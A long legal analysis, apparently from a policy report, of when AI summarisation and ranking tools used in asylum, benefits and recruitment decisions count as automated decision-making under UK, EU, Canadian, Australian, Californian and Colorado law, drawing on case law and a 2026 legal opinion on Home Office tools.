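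Davis and Schwemer's example, LEGALESE, is closer to a summary tool than a credit score is. It searches for earlier cases similar to the one an official is deciding, such as a claim for a welfare benefit. The official still decides the claim, but the precedents LEGALESE finds may determine how the official sees it. Davis and Schwemer argue that "decision" should include recommendations and other measures that lead to a particular outcome for someone.

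An obvious objection is that this makes the word "solely" redundant. Davis and Schwemer reply that a decision with human input stays outside Article 22, but an earlier step may be a separate decision that software made alone. This is a good answer, and the CJEU's reasoning six months later was broadly similar. But the answer does not show that the earlier step had a significant effect, and Davis and Schwemer do not work out whether a search by LEGALESE would have one.

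### Candidates nobody reads

The argument is much easier to make for rankings of people. If a recruiter reads only the top 40 of 400 applications, no person has considered the other 360 candidates, however long the recruiter spends on those 40.

Most of the employers the ICO examined regarded their recruitment tools as decision support, but the ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* explains how they came to use them for solely automated decisions. The tools analysed written applications or skills tests and gave each candidate a suitability score, which is a form of profiling. Employers generally said managers had to review the scores, usually on a dashboard, and manually select who went through to the next stage.

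The employers could not consistently show how they stopped managers from relying too heavily on the scores when there were many applications. The ICO frequently saw evidence that managers were unlikely to look at the scores or answers of low-scoring candidates. In the ICO's example, a tool rates candidates red, amber or green. The manager has been trained to review everyone, but she starts with the greens, looks at some of the ambers and only glances at the reds before rejecting them. The ICO treats the rejections of the red candidates as solely automated, even though the manager clicked the button herself.

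So one recruitment round can include both decisions with meaningful human involvement and decisions that are effectively automated. A manager weighs the answers of a candidate rated green but rejects a candidate rated red on the score alone, which is the selective automation that Binns and Veale described. Averaging human involvement across all candidates would hide this difference. The ICO therefore expects employers to involve a person meaningfully in the decision about every candidate or to apply the safeguards for automated decision-making. It does not accept human involvement in designing the scoring system as enough, because that work ends long before anyone applies.

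Using a tool to rank people does not necessarily make a decision automated. In another of the ICO's examples, a tool ranks candidates by their interview answers, and a recruiter then reviews all the scores, profiles and answers, consults other material such as CVs, and decides on each candidate. This counts as meaningful involvement, though it uses up much of the time the tool was supposed to save.

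The findings concern the employers that the ICO engaged with, so they can't show how common the practice is across the economy. The ICO cites a survey of 1,000 UK human resources and recruitment professionals by Zinc, a company that sells background checks, in which 37% said they automated rejections entirely. By contrast, the employers in the ICO's own work mostly believed, or said they believed, that a person was deciding.

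Rankings of passages need separate treatment. When the DBS tool discards the parts of a referral that fall below its cut-off, the caseworker still considers the person, but with less information. A summary with a missing page creates the same problem, and the ICO's reasoning about unread candidates does not resolve it.

### How far back the decision goes

Every briefing shapes the decision it informs. A junior colleague writing a covering note and an interpreter condensing a long answer both choose which facts to include. Search engines and document indexes also affect what an official reads. If choosing facts always counted as deciding, a routine file might contain dozens of decisions, and the ADM rules would cover much of ordinary office work.

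They would also cover tools that improve decisions. Douglas (2025), in *Understanding Right to Explanation and Automated Decision-Making in Europe’s GDPR*, suggests software that prompts officials to consider factors they might have overlooked, or shows how they and their colleagues decided similar cases. Such software is meant to influence the decision, and applicants could benefit from it.

The junior colleague is the easiest of these cases. Article 22 restricts automated processing, and Davis and Schwemer point out that data protection law does not try to regulate how people exercise their own discretion. The search engine is harder because it is automated and affects the outcome. Supporters of this view therefore need a limit on what counts as part of the decision, and they have proposed several.

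The CJEU treats an output as a decision only when the later decision draws strongly on it. Nathan Genicot points out in Verfassungsblog that the same score could therefore be a decision when one bank treats it as conclusive but not when another weighs it with other evidence. This is awkward for the scoring agency, which must inform people before it processes their data and may not yet know how the bank will use the score. A department that runs its own summarisation tool is better placed to find out how its officials use the output, since it can record how often they open the source material and study what they do with it.

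Genicot suggests that the law could treat every credit agency score as a decision, whatever its later use. He mentions the US Fair Credit Reporting Act, which already requires agencies to disclose scores and the main factors that lowered them. An equivalent rule for AI summaries would treat every summary of evidence in, say, an asylum or benefits case as a decision. Departments would know in advance that the rule applied, but it would also apply to a summary that an official had checked line by line against the interview.

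Davis and Schwemer would consider only how the automated step affects the person subject to the decision, not whether human involvement was meaningful. This test is harder to apply than it looks, because they accept that the less a human contributes, the more the software does, so a court would still have to find out what the human contributed.

The ICO asks instead whether a person considered each individual. If nobody read a job application, the answer is clearly no. An official who has read a one-page summary and perhaps a third of the interview has considered the applicant to some degree, but the recruitment findings do not establish how much reading is enough.

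The EU's AI Act sets a different limit, material influence on the outcome, and adds a right to an explanation of the AI system's role in a decision. That right, in Article 86, does not require the decision to be solely automated, so it seems well suited to summaries, but it applies only to high-risk systems. If a provider successfully argues that its summarisation tool is merely preparatory, the applicant also loses the right to an explanation.

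Palmiotto's approach depends least on finding exactly where the decision is made. If an output serves as evidence, the rules on evidence should apply to it. The CJEU has held that people in asylum procedures have a right to be heard, which includes commenting on the evidence against them. An applicant who saw the summary could point to page 42 without having to prove that the official relied on it, but she would first have to know that the summary existed.

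## The view that ordinary legal duties already cover these tools

A lawyer for the asylum applicant could argue that whoever made the decision, the official or the software, had to consider the explanation on page 42, and that neither did. Judges in Britain and other common-law countries were setting decisions aside on such grounds long before data protection law existed. Under the rules they developed, known as public law, a public authority must consider the relevant evidence, avoid serious mistakes of fact and give the person affected a fair hearing.

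None of these duties depends on the word "solely". They apply whether an official has read the whole interview, a summary of it or nothing at all, so people who take this view think the dispute about the ADM label matters less than it seems to. They can also point to several cases in which a decision-maker relied on a summary written by another person rather than a tool, and the complaints were much the same as the applicant's.

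### Rulings on summaries that people wrote

In *Morgan v United States* (1936), agents who sold livestock at the Kansas City stockyards challenged the maximum fees that the US Secretary of Agriculture had set for them. They complained that he had neither heard nor read the evidence and had relied on private conversations with his staff. The Supreme Court held that subordinates could take, sift and analyse the evidence, but that the person who decided had to consider it himself. It sent the case back for a lower court to look into the complaint.

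The case returned to the Supreme Court in 1938. The Secretary had testified that he looked at parts of the record and read the agents' written arguments. The agents still won, because officials who had argued the government's side had also drafted his findings, and the agents had no chance to answer those findings. In 1941, however, the Court said that nobody should have questioned the Secretary about how he reached his decision. The agents had a right to a decision-maker who considered the evidence, but they could not normally cross-examine him to check whether he had.

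The Privy Council, then New Zealand's highest court of appeal, ruled against a dairy board that had relied on a committee's report to decide which company farmers in an area would supply. The committee had heard the farmers and companies, then sent the board its recommendations without setting out what the witnesses had said. The Privy Council ruled that the board, which adopted the recommendations, had decided in ignorance of the evidence. The New Zealand Law Reports entry for *Jeffs and Others v New Zealand Dairy Production Marketing Board and Others* (1967) lists the "duty to consider all the evidence" among the issues. The Privy Council accepted that an accurate summary could have been enough in some circumstances, if it had adequately disclosed the evidence and arguments.

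An official who refused a claim because a tool had written "Credibility: low", without reading what the applicant had said, would be in much the same position as the dairy board.

The next case is the closest of these to the missing page 42, because the summary left out a fact. Wentworth (1986), in *Minister for Aboriginal Affairs v Peko-Wallsend Ltd*, explains that the mining company Peko had found a rich uranium deposit, Ranger 68, on land in Australia's Northern Territory that an Aboriginal group was claiming. At a public inquiry, the company's witness was vague about where the deposit lay, so the commissioner underestimated how much the company would lose if the group received the land. Peko then told the minister the true location, and later contacted his successor. After a change of government in March 1983, officials gave a third minister a summary of the outstanding claims. It mentioned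 neither Ranger 68 nor anything Peko had written since the inquiry, and he approved the grant.

The High Court of Australia ruled unanimously against the minister. He had to consider the harm the grant would do to others, using up-to-date information. Two judges said expressly that the law treated him as knowing what his department knew, so it was no defence that his officials had not told him.

The judges still allowed ministers to use summaries. *Minister for Aboriginal Affairs and another v Peko-Wallsend Limited and others*, an online digest, quotes a passage accepting that a minister cannot read all the relevant papers and may reasonably rely on a summary. Not every omission makes a decision unlawful, either. Wentworth reports Justice Mason's view that a fact may be too insignificant to have affected the decision, and that the decision-maker generally decides how much weight to give a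 fact. Justice Brennan required attention only to "the salient facts which gave shape and substance to the matter". Page 42 is clearly salient if the official refuses the asylum claim because of the conflicting dates, but it may not be if she believes the applicant about the attack and refuses for some other reason.

England's Court of Appeal faced a similar problem in 2005. Ministers had banned kava-kava, a herbal remedy for anxiety, as a medicine and in food. Professor Ernst, a leading expert, had published an analysis of the evidence and opposed the ban. According to Casemine's *National Association of Health Stores & Anor v. Department of Health*, an unsigned summary of the judgment, the health stores argued that ministers had acted without knowing this. The government replied that its civil servants knew, and that the law attributed their knowledge to ministers.

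The court rejected the government's argument and held that ministers must know enough, or hear enough from their officials, to take everything legally relevant into account. The health stores still lost, because officials had told the minister who signed the medicines ban that Professor Ernst disagreed, and had summarised his objections. The minister did not have to read the analysis itself.

The two courts treated officials' knowledge differently, but for compatible reasons. The Australian judges attributed officials' knowledge to the minister to show that he had ignored something his department knew, whereas the English judges refused to let the government use such knowledge to make up for a poor briefing. Under either approach, the Home Office could not defend a refusal by showing that the explanation on page 42 was somewhere in its computer system.

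English judges still apply this reasoning to large decisions. In 2021 the High Court set aside the approval of a £1.7 billion road tunnel at Stonehenge. Local Government Lawyer's *Government failed to consider impact assessments in full* reports that the transport secretary had not taken into account two appraisals of the effects on the site's heritage. *The Stonehenge Tunnel case*, by the barristers Hutton, Grogan and colleagues, attributes the ruling partly to the inadequate information ministers had.

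### When no colleague wrote the briefing

In an asylum office, the official takes the minister's place and the software takes the place of the minister's staff, but the law does not treat the software as staff. The Carltona principle, named after a 1943 case, allows officials to act in a minister's name. FTB Chambers' *Government Powers* (2020) quotes the reason for it, that a minister's functions are "so multifarious" that nobody could attend to all of them personally. The official who refuses asylum is therefore using the Home Secretary's power. Software holds no office, so the Home Secretary cannot be treated as having considered page 42 just because the software processed it.

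In practice, a minister who doubts a briefing can ask its author what she left out and why. The author may remember or can check the file, and she can give evidence if the case reaches court. If an official asks a language model the same question, the reply will be newly generated text, not a recollection of how the model wrote the summary.

With a summarisation tool, it is also possible that nobody in the office knows what is missing. In the kava-kava case, some civil servants knew about Professor Ernst's objections. But the official who decides an asylum claim may not have conducted the interview. She may read only the summary, and the one colleague who heard about the Ethiopian calendar may be busy with other cases and not realise that it matters.

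Software makes a court's work easier in one respect. If the department has kept both the summary and the transcript, a judge can compare them, and an expert can do the same for 1,000 cases. Briefings by people leave a less complete record, since a minister may also have heard something in an informal conversation.

A department learns over the years which of its staff write reliable briefings, but it has to test a model systematically to learn how far it can trust it. Much therefore depends on how thoroughly the law requires the department to investigate a model before adopting it.

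### An opinion on the asylum tools

Three barristers, Robin Allen KC, Dee Masters and Joshua Jackson, considered this question in Open Rights Group's *The Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools by Government*, a joint legal opinion dated 22 February 2026 and published in March. They examined two Home Office tools. Asylum Case Summarisation (ACS) summarises interview transcripts, and Asylum Policy Search (APS) answers officials' questions from the department's notes on countries of origin.

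Open Rights Group, which commissioned the opinion, campaigns against the tools. Its announcement, *Home Office use of AI in asylum cases likely to be unlawful*, calls for an immediate ban, which goes further than anything the barristers propose. The barristers worked from public documents, and their opinion does not bind any court. They cite no judgment on either tool and expect judges to consider the main questions in due course. They also warn that public law developed on the assumption that a rational human makes the decision, so it is uncertain how judges will apply it to AI.

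The barristers base their argument about testing on the duty to make reasonable enquiries before deciding something. 11KBW, a barristers' chambers, traces this duty to the House of Lords' ruling in *Tameside*, a 1970s dispute. The barristers argue that the Home Office owes a heightened version of it because a mistake can send someone back to persecution. In their view, the department should measure how often each tool is wrong, find out whether decisions get worse, test for bias, and consider alternatives such as an index showing where the transcript mentions each subject. It should then take the results into account when deciding whether to adopt the tools, and keep monitoring them afterwards.

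The Home Office did some of this. It ran trials and published an evaluation in which 9% of ACS summaries were inaccurate. The barristers object that nobody outside the department knows what it counted as inaccurate. For APS, the department seems to have asked users how confident they were in the tool without measuring errors.

This argument will be harder to win than you might expect from the list of missing tests. Public authorities have considerable freedom to decide how much to investigate, and a court normally intervenes only when no reasonable authority could have been satisfied with the information it had. A department that has run a trial and published the results is not easy to challenge. But courts examine asylum decisions unusually closely, and the Home Office itself said that its trial of ACS was too small to test fully for differences between groups of applicants, so it would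 have to explain why it went ahead anyway.

The argument about relevant evidence is stronger. In an asylum case from 2000, Lord Justice Sedley said that decision-makers must take everything material into account. The Immigration Rules also require officials to consider all the relevant facts. The barristers conclude that officials must consider this material themselves, and that it is not enough for a tool to have processed it. When officials rely on a summary in place of the interview, and the summary omits something relevant, there is a significant risk that the decision is unlawful.

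The barristers concede that no issue arises if the official uses the summary but properly considers all of the source material. They also concede, in a footnote, that on their current understanding officials are not delegating their decisions to the tools or giving up their judgment, though this could change depending on how officials use the tools.

With these concessions, the opinion comes close to the view that a summary is only an aid. The dispute is then mainly about whether officials read the transcript. The Home Office says they must, but the barristers suspect they do not always do so, because a full reading would use up the time the tool is supposed to save. Their suspicion is reasonable, but it is not evidence. An official who already knows the outline of an account can probably read 50 pages faster, so the tool could save some time even if every official read every page.

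A refusal can also be unlawful because the official got a fact wrong. The barristers cite a 2004 Court of Appeal ruling, *E v Secretary of State for the Home Department*, which sets four conditions. The mistake must be about an existing fact, it must be possible to establish that fact objectively, the applicant and her advisers must not have caused the mistake, and it must have played a material part in the reasoning.

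Suppose the summary gives the year of the attack as 2005 where the transcript has 2015, and the official relies on the wrong year to refuse the claim. The transcript proves the mistake, and the applicant did not cause it. A summary that leaves out page 42 is harder to challenge as an error of fact, because every sentence in it may be true. The omission becomes an error of fact if the official goes on to write that the applicant offered no explanation. A general error rate cannot prove that a particular applicant's summary contained a mistake or that the official relied on it, since her summary may have been accurate or the official may have noticed the mistake.

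### A right to see the summary

The barristers' boldest claim is that fairness gives applicants a right to know that the Home Office is using AI in their case and how, and to receive the summary. Since applicants apparently do not get this information, the barristers consider the current practice likely to be unlawful. EIN, an immigration law news service, highlighted this conclusion in *Legal opinion argues Home Office’s use of AI in determining asylum claims*. The claim is strongest for ACS, because applicants are well placed to tell whether a summary of their own interview is right.

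Older cases offer this view some support. When the government banned oral snuff, it kept the scientific advice behind the ban from an affected manufacturer. Lord Justice Taylor called this "unfair and unlawful", according to the digest *Regina v Secretary of State for Health, ex parte United States Tobacco*. The barristers also compare the asylum summaries to a 2008 case in which the body that assesses medicines for the health service in England had refused to give a drug company a working copy of its economic model. Without one, the company could not properly test the model's reliability.

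However, the advice on snuff came from independent experts. According to Casemine's list of precedents for the kava-kava ruling, ministers may usually consider their own civil servants' advice without disclosing it, provided it raises no new issue. A lawyer for the Home Office would say that an AI summary is internal advice of this kind, and that the applicant can already get the transcript and the recording.

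There are two good replies. First, civil servants' advice is kept confidential partly because they may be less frank if others will read it, and that reason does not apply to a language model. Second, a summary does raise a new issue if it adds something not in the transcript, such as an invented date or a comment on the applicant's consistency. An applicant cannot answer such an addition by rereading her own words. These replies make disclosure look fair, but they do not settle whether the law requires it.

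The government's AI Playbook favours openness about the use of AI, but the barristers doubt that the Playbook as a whole legally binds the Home Office. They use it mainly to show what a court might expect of a reasonable and fair department.

### Data protection, equality and Article 3

Data protection law contains other duties that apply even when a person makes the decision. An organisation must keep personal data accurate and tell people what it is using their data for. People can ask for a copy of their data and have mistakes corrected. A summary of someone's asylum interview is personal data. According to the opinion for the Open Rights Group, the Home Office therefore breaches these duties if ACS produces an inaccurate summary, if the department does not tell applicants that it will use the tool, or if applicants cannot see the summary and correct it.

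The Data Protection Act 2018 defines inaccurate data as "incorrect or misleading as to any matter of fact", so a summary can be inaccurate even when its dates are right. The sentence about two different years is correct, but it is arguably misleading without the explanation about the calendar. Article 16 of the UK GDPR also lets people have incomplete data completed, for example by adding their own statement. This right seems well suited to omissions. The applicant could ask the Home Office to add the explanation to the summary, but she would need to do so before the official decides, because correcting the summary afterwards does not reverse the refusal.

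The Home Office can avoid these duties through an immigration exemption, but only where complying would be likely to prejudice effective immigration control. The barristers cannot see how telling people about the tool or showing them its output would do that. Open Rights Group and the3million, a group that campaigns for EU citizens in the UK, brought a court case that led to changes in an earlier version of the exemption.

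Equality law also requires public authorities to have due regard to the need to eliminate discrimination in their work, even when a person is involved in the process. In *Bridges* (2020), the Court of Appeal held that South Wales Police had breached this duty because it had not properly checked whether its facial recognition software was biased by race or sex. The force argued, among other things, that an officer looked at each match before anyone acted on it, but the court did not accept this as a substitute for checking the software.

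The Home Office assessed the effects on equality during its trials but has declined to publish the assessment. The barristers therefore claim only that they cannot be satisfied that the department complied with the duty, not that it breached it. If the assessment is thorough, this part of their case largely fails.

Article 3 of the European Convention on Human Rights prohibits torture and inhuman or degrading treatment. It also prevents a state from sending someone to a country where they face a real risk of such treatment, so the state has to assess the risk independently and rigorously. The barristers say relying on AI to determine claims could not meet this standard. They think using AI within the process could be compatible with Article 3 if there are appropriate safeguards and a human makes the final decision. But they think the assessment would probably not be rigorous enough if the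 tools created a risk that officials would overlook material facts and the department did not adequately reduce that risk.

They count a robust appeals process among the safeguards. Applicants can usually appeal against a refusal to the First-tier Tribunal, where a judge can read page 42 and reach a different conclusion. A court might therefore find the system as a whole rigorous enough even if the first decision was not. How strong this answer is depends on the appeal system, which the government has proposed to reform, and on whether the applicant can use it effectively.

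### People who do not know about the tool

The Home Office does not tell applicants that it uses ACS. In reply to a freedom of information request, it said that it did not need to, because the tool is an additional aid and the official must still review the full transcript. This is a serious problem for the view that ordinary duties are enough, because an applicant cannot correct a summary if she does not know it exists.

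Sometimes this does not matter. If the refusal letter mentions the conflicting dates, the applicant's lawyer can find page 42 in the transcript and raise it on appeal without learning why the official missed it. An applicant without a lawyer is much less likely to do this, particularly if she does not read English.

Other people receive no letter that would alert them to a mistake. If a DBS caseworker closes a referral because the summary omitted a page, the children a ban would have protected have nothing to appeal against, and probably never learn about the referral. If a ranking tool puts someone's case near the bottom of a queue, that person notices only a long wait.

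Going to court is also difficult. A claimant must normally apply within three months for judicial review, in which a judge examines whether a public decision was lawful. Someone who learns about the tool a year later may be too late. Once a case is under way, the government must be open with the court about how it made the decision, but the claimant needs an arguable case to get that far.

The second legal challenge to the Stonehenge tunnel shows how much disclosure matters. The Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *RSSWHS Ltd v SST Press Summary* (2024) records that the transport secretary gave the claimants the minister's briefing before the hearing, and they based one of their grounds on it. The challenge failed, but the claimants were able to put their criticism of the briefing to a judge.

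Campaign groups can do some of this work for applicants. The duties to make enquiries and to consider equality apply when a department adopts a tool, so a group can challenge the policy without finding someone whose summary was wrong. Campaigners challenged the Home Office's visa-sorting tool in broadly this way before the department withdrew it. But groups also need information. Open Rights Group asked for technical specifications and user guidance in October 2025. The reply came in February 2026, after a complaint to the ICO, and contained little of substance.

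Public law does not generally apply to private employers, so many people affected by these tools cannot use it. A job applicant whom a company's ranking tool places 300th out of 400 has to rely on equality and data protection law instead. If the company doesn't tell her about the tool, she faces the same difficulty as the asylum applicant.

The right of access is a partial way round this problem. Anyone can ask an organisation for the personal data it holds about them, without first proving that it used AI. If the Home Office has kept the ACS summary and no exemption applies, its reply should include the contents. An adviser who knows about the tool could make this request right after the interview and repeat it before the decision. But the department normally has a month to reply, and the official may have refused the claim by then.

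## Where other laws draw the line between assisting and deciding

A Canadian federal department that uses software to summarise case files must assess the tool and publish the result before using it on real cases, even if an official makes every decision. People whose cases it handles should therefore not need an access request to find out about the tool. In California, a business that uses the same tool with enough human involvement does not have to notify anyone under the state's rules on automated decisions.

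Laws differ in their trigger, the wording that determines which tools they cover. While California was still drafting its rules, the law firm Debevoise & Plimpton's *CPPA Proposed Rulemaking Package Part 2* (2025) compared triggers around the world. Most laws, including those of the EU and the UK, covered only solely automated decisions or excluded decisions with human involvement. Canada and Australia also covered technology that helps a person decide. California has since moved closer to the EU and the UK, while Colorado has adopted a test based on a tool's influence on the decision and expressly excludes summaries.

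### Canada and Australia

The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* defines an automated decision system as "any technology that either assists or replaces the judgment of human decision-makers". The Directive took effect on 1 April 2019, and departments had to comply by April 2020. It is internal government policy, not a statute. It binds about 97 federal institutions but not provinces or private companies, and some federal bodies, such as the Canada Revenue Agency, are exempt.

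The word "assists" is broad, so the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* gives examples of systems the Directive covers. They include a tool that generates "a summary of relevant client information for officers to determine eligibility to a program" and a tool that filters job applicants for interview. The Directive applies even if an officer makes the final decision. It also applies to a pilot if its outputs contribute to decisions about real people.

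A tool that summarises a news article for colleagues is out of scope, because no decision about a person depends on it. Spam filters, checks that a form is complete, and sorting by criteria set in legislation, such as age, are also out of scope. The guide doesn't mention transcription. A transcript gives the officer information, but turning speech into text involves little judgement, so a bare transcript is harder to classify than a summary.

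Australia's law has a narrower trigger and imposes a much lighter duty. The Privacy and Other Legislation Amendment Act 2024 adds a transparency duty to the Privacy Act from 10 December 2026. The duty applies when an organisation has arranged for a computer program to make a decision, or to do something "substantially and directly related" to making one. It applies only if the program uses someone's personal information and the decision could reasonably be expected to significantly affect that person's rights or interests. Granting or refusing a benefit is an example.

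The organisation must then describe in its privacy policy the kinds of decisions and personal information involved. This duty does not entitle anyone to an explanation of their own case. The Act does not expressly exclude summarising, transcribing or organising information, so whether the duty covers these tasks depends on the words "substantially" and "directly". A summary that an officer reads just before deciding is directly related to the decision, but whether it is substantially related presumably depends on how much she relies on it.

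### California

California's regulations apply to businesses, not public bodies. They cover significant decisions in areas such as lending, education, employment and healthcare, as the law firm Kegler Brown explains. The board of the state's privacy regulator approved them on 24 July 2025, according to Lowenstein Sandler's *Automated Decision Making Under the Microscope*. They took effect on 1 January 2026, but businesses have until 1 January 2027 to comply with the part on automated decisions.

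An early draft of the CPPA's regulations would have covered many summarisation tools. It applied to technology that "substantially facilitates" a human decision, meaning that a person uses the output as "a key factor" (AGORA, *CPPA Draft Risk Assessment and Automated Decisionmaking Technology Regulations*). The regulator removed this wording in May 2025 after broad criticism. The final text, quoted by the law firm Faegre Drinker (2025), covers only technology that replaces or "substantially replaces" human decision-making, the latter meaning that a business bases a decision on the output and no person is properly involved.

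A reviewer counts as involved only if she knows how to interpret and use the output, has the authority to change the decision, and analyses the output together with any other relevant information.

The last condition makes the test stricter than it first appears. Suppose a recruiter reads a one-page summary of a job interview and rejects the candidate without opening the transcript. She understands the summary and has the authority to disagree with it, but she has not analysed the other relevant information. Read literally, the regulations treat this as a decision made without human involvement, in which the summary replaced her judgement. A lawyer for the employer would argue that a summary cannot replace a decision if it proposes no outcome. JD Supra's *New CCPA Risk Assessment and Automated Decision-making Technology Regulations* notes that the final text does not define "replacing", so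 this argument may succeed.

The regulations exclude some technologies by name, including spellchecking, databases and spreadsheets, provided they do not replace human decisions. National Law Review's version of the list does not include summarising or transcribing. An employer therefore has to rely on what its recruiters do, rather than on this exclusion, to keep a summarisation tool outside the regulations.

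### Colorado

In 2024 Colorado became the first US state to pass a comprehensive AI law, but the state replaced it before it took effect. An executive order by President Trump in December 2025 criticised the law as excessive regulation. The AI developer xAI sued in April 2026, and the US Department of Justice intervened on the company's side, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026). Governor Polis signed the replacement on 14 May 2026. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, although another law firm, Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), warned in May that xAI's pending lawsuit could delay it.

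The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) begins with a definition almost as broad as Canada's, covering computer output that people use to "make, guide, or assist" a decision about someone. It then excludes any tool that an individual uses "solely to summarize, organize, translate, draft, route, or present information for human review". Transcription isn't listed, though a bare transcript arguably just presents information.

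EU law uses "solely" to limit which decisions are protected, whereas Colorado uses it to limit which tools are excluded. A tool that summarises an interview and also scores the applicant does not "solely" summarise, so it is not excluded. A separate provision has much the same effect, because it treats using a system to summarise information for human review as a consequential decision only if the system also produces a score, ranking, recommendation or "other inference" that materially influences the outcome.

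An output materially influences a decision if it is more than a minimal factor and affects the outcome. The Colorado Department of Law's *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026) proposed two versions of this test for a public hearing on 26 October. Under the first, a factor is minimal only if its effect is trifling, and it matters whether the decision-maker saw the primary evidence or only the output. The second is less strict for businesses, because a factor may count as minimal if independent factors played a significantly larger role.

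Both drafts presume that an output, such as a score or ranking, influenced the decision if it concerns the individual, matches the eventual outcome, and was either seen by the decision-maker or used to screen the information she received. The business can rebut the presumption. Under the stricter draft, for example, it could show that she recorded her own judgement before she had access to the output.

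The drafts define an "other inference" as "any opinion, characterization, or non-objective conclusion", so the wording of a summary would matter. "The applicant gave different years for the attack" is probably an objective statement about the interview, while "The applicant's account is inconsistent" is arguably a characterization. An official might draw the same conclusion from both, but only the second clearly puts the exclusion at risk.

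The Act entitles the people it protects to notice that a tool is in use and, within 30 days of an adverse outcome, a description of the tool's role. They can also ask for a human to reconsider the decision, as far as this is "commercially reasonable". The reviewer must consider the available primary evidence and must not default to the system's output. This is a good standard for anyone using summaries, but it applies only after an adverse outcome and only if the Act covers the tool.

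### Three tools for a benefits officer

Suppose an officer decides applications for hardship grants. On page 3 of an interview transcript, an applicant mentions £4,000 in savings. On page 20, she explains that the money belongs to her mother.

The office could use any of three tools:

- **A plain summary** reports the applicant's statements under neutral headings. It mentions the savings but omits the explanation.
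- **A summary with a flag** is the same page with the line "Credibility: low" at the top.
- **A ranked list** puts 200 applications in order of apparent need. The officer reads the top 40, and the other 160 applicants get nothing.

With either summary, the officer reads the page, skims the interview and refuses the grant. The table does not show whether each law applies to this office. California's regulations would not apply, and Colorado's Act binds a "person doing business in Colorado", which may not include a state agency even though the Act lists public benefits among its subjects. In the table, "Clear" means that the law clearly covers the tool.

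| Law and trigger | Plain summary | Summary with a flag | Ranked list, top fifth read |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Canada:** assists or replaces judgement | **Clear.** The official guide lists summaries for eligibility officers. | **Clear.** The flag is also an assessment of the applicant. | **Clear.** The tool filters applicants by its own criteria. |
| **California:** replaces or substantially replaces a human decision | **Arguable.** A skim may not count as analysing the other information. | **Arguable.** The same question arises, because the test looks at the review and not at the type of output. | **Clear.** Nobody reviewed the 160 applications. |
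| **Colorado:** materially influences the decision | **Outside.** The Act expressly excludes tools that only summarise. | **Arguable.** The exclusion no longer applies, but the office may show that the flag had little effect. | **Clear.** The ranking determined who was refused. |
| **Australia:** substantially and directly related to the decision | **Arguable.** It depends on how much she relied on the page. | **Arguable.** The case is stronger, since the flag bears on whether to believe the applicant. | **Clear.** The ranking settled 160 outcomes. |
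| **EU:** based solely on automated processing | **Arguable, but weak.** SCHUFA concerned a score, not a neutral account. | **Arguable.** The case is strong if officers nearly always refuse flagged applicants. | **Clear.** No person considered the 160 applicants. |
| **UK:** no meaningful human involvement | **Arguable.** She may not have considered the explanation on page 20. | **Arguable.** Reliance on profiling is an additional factor. | **Clear.** The regulator's draft guidance treats unread rejections as solely automated. |

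All six laws cover ranked lists, even though the conditions under which they apply have little in common. The laws differ most on plain summaries, which Canada's Directive clearly covers and Colorado's Act clearly excludes.

The omission of page 20 would not change the result in Colorado. Even if the officer had refused the applicant without opening the interview, the Act would not entitle her to notice of the tool or a description of its role. Under the stricter draft rule, it matters whether a decision-maker saw the primary evidence, but only for tools that the Act already covers. Summaries are therefore excluded from the test that would be most useful for them. The exclusion makes sense if a summary's main danger is an unwanted opinion, but it works badly if the danger is a missing fact.

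The laws also differ in how much they protect the people they cover. In Australia, 160 applicants whose applications nobody read would get only an entry in a privacy policy.

### The cost of a wide trigger and the escape from a narrow one

A wide trigger can cover ordinary office software. Canada's guide lists "presenting information from multiple sources to an officer" as a covered activity, so a search function like the one probation staff use in England and Wales could well fall within the Directive. A word processor that drafts the reasons for a refusal might also be covered, but one that only formats the refusal letter would not, since it doesn't help anyone judge the case.

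The California Privacy Protection Agency's *Proposed Text of Regulations* (2024) excluded spreadsheets from its rules on automated decision-making but forbade businesses to use them to evade those rules. In its example, a business uses a spreadsheet to run a regression on its best managers' personal information and find their common characteristics, then finds and promotes junior employees who share them. The draft treated this as automated decision-making, which seems right because the business was using the spreadsheet to select people. But the agency left the example out of the final text, as National Law Review notes.

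Legislators can instead exclude products by name, but such lists go out of date. Colorado's list has 14 entries, from firewalls to spell-checking. It excludes spreadsheets only if they don't use machine learning or large language models. It sets no such condition for spell-checking, although some products that began as spell-checkers now rewrite whole paragraphs.

A narrow trigger can let organisations avoid the rules by using nominal reviewers, like some of the managers in the ICO's recruitment cases. National Law Review describes California's version as a "human involvement" exception that lets organisations avoid the burden of compliance. The three conditions should in principle stop a reviewer from merely clicking "approve", but the business judges for itself whether it meets them. If it decides that it does, it need not tell anyone about the tool.

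A reviewer's workload could show that they are not properly analysing the files. A reviewer who completes 200 files in an eight-hour day has less than two and a half minutes for each, which is hardly enough to analyse a 50-page interview. An investigator would need the log to find out how many files the reviewer completed.

Colorado's draft suggests also checking whether the decision-maker recorded an independent judgement before seeing the output. This works for a score, because an officer can read the file and write down her view before looking at the number. It doesn't work when she reads a summary instead of the file, because she has nothing to base a judgement on until she has read the summary.

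Canada's Directive applies regardless of the quality of human review, so a nominal review does not exempt a tool. This means the Directive covers many low-risk tools, so some of its duties depend on a tool's impact.

### How Canada scales the duties

A department works out a tool's impact with a questionnaire, the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*. It has 65 questions about risk, worth up to 169 points, and 41 about how the department reduces that risk, worth up to 75. The risk score places the tool on one of four levels, each about a quarter of the scale. If the department earns at least 80% of the points for reducing risk, it deducts 15% from the risk score.

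For example, a summarisation tool that scores 90 has 53% of the maximum and falls into Level III, high impact. If the department earns 60 of the 75 points for its precautions, the score drops to 76.5, or 45%, and the tool moves down to Level II, which carries fewer duties.

The version of the Directive in force from 2023 set out these duties in a table. At Level I, a department needs no expert review and no special notice to the public. From Level II, at least one qualified expert must review the system, and the department must publish the review or a plain-language summary of it. At Level III, staff must complete training courses, and the department's most senior official must approve the system. At Level IV, only the Treasury Board can approve it. Amendments in June 2025 strengthened testing, transparency and senior accountability but kept the four levels.

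At every level, departments must test for bias and other factors that could make outcomes unfair, monitor results, consult their lawyers and tell people how they can challenge a decision. They must also complete and publish the 106-question questionnaire, even for a tool with almost no impact.

This deals with the burden of a wide trigger better than excluding summaries altogether, because a summary of a disability claim and a summary of a parking application need not carry the same duties. But departments that do not know the answer to a question must choose the option with the lowest score, so on a risk question, a department that has never examined a danger gets a lower impact score than one that has examined it and found it serious. Publishing the answers helps only if someone outside the department checks them.

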